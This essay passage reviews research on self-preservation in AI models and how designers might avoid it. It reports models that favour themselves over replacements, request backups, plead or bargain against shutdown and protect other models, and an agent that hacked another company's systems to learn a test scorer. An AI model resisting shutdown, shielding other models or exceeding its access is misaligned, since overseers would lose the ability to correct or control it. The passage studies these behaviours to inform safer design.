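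Another approach is to give the same model different roles. As *Existential Indifference* (2026) explains, the model in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is sometimes the system a company already uses and sometimes the proposed replacement. A model that invents costs of switching in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second seems to favour itself. A general dislike of change wouldn't explain this, since a model that disliked change would favour the existing system in both roles. But a model might also argue for whichever side it is on, as a barrister does, without wanting to survive.

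A request for a backup copy would be more revealing, since an agent that wanted only a catalogue would have no use for a backup once the catalogue was finished. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts such requests as resisting shutdown, along with pleading, bargaining and playing on the user's guilt.

Whatever goals today's models have by default, developers can train a model to defend its own existence. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on examples in which an AI explains what its shutdown would destroy, such as its working relationships. In later conversations, these models argued for their own continued operation. Prompts may have a similar effect. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models under threat made more risky choices when a prompt stressed their task, their own value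 or their long-term interests. The paper attributes all three increases to a stronger tendency towards self-preservation, but a model told that its mission matters most could take risks for the sake of the mission rather than to preserve itself.

Some models protect other models. University of California researchers who observed this behavior thought the models might be copying human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Neither explanation involves a wish to survive. Agents can also cause serious trouble for reasons unrelated to survival. For example, an agent might break into another company's computers during a test just to find out how the test's scorer works.

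*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating means that there is some evidence but that the tests have serious limitations, especially as guides to behaviour outside the laboratory. It does not mean that the risk is small. The programming tests are more recent and more realistic, but they cover only goals given to the models as part of the task. An agent that acquired its own goal during training might behave differently. The tests would also give a perfect score to an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request.

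### What should designers set?

A designer can keep a machine running without giving it a survival goal. For example, a hospital can fit a ventilator with a battery so that it works through a power cut, and a doctor can still turn it off. Even if staying on is useful for nearly every task, designers can provide for it this way and let people decide when to turn the machine off.

The leading developers say they don't want their models to resist shutdown. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut them down, though they may express disagreement. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about the truth, as one value among many. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models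 should behave, has barred them from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as ends in themselves. That rule alone doesn't cover an agent like Kimi that stays on only to hand in a repair, so developers also need a rule that models must obey authorised requests to stop.

Aligning AI systems with human values does not require giving them a love of life just because people have one. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that the usual proposal is to build machines that do what we want, not machines that act as if they wanted what we want. If Ruth wants to live, a machine that serves her should help keep her alive, but it doesn't follow that the machine should try to keep itself alive.

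Dale and Saad also question whether evolved human values are a good target. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. If natural selection gave us some of our values without regard to their truth, as Street argues, perhaps we should trust those values less too. A bias towards our own species could be one of them, and designers who copied human preferences into an AI system would copy the bias.

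Dale and Saad think designers should worry about these arguments whether or not they succeed, because a capable machine might change its values in response to an unsound argument as well as a sound one. A safe machine could become dangerous by responding badly to one philosophical argument, whereas a correct response to one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous machine safe. They therefore want machines that change their values too little rather than too much, and that let people correct them. This is a strong objection to Campolo's agent, which would revise its goals as it learned, perhaps before anybody could check the revisions.

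Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In one of their examples, three versions of a model consider an argument that human death isn't really bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If each had a 10% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, all three would vote to kill one time in 1,000. Versions of one model would probably share many of their mistakes, so the real risk could be much higher. Dale and Saad also admit that the scheme works only when it is safe to do nothing for a while, which is not the case when driving on a motorway.

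These arguments do not rule out that an AI system's survival matters for its own sake. Dale and Saad note that some systems may be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally, and that aligning them could then violate their rights. If so, people would owe such a system some consideration before deleting it, because deletion would harm it. That reason would apply equally to a system that had never learned anything about science.
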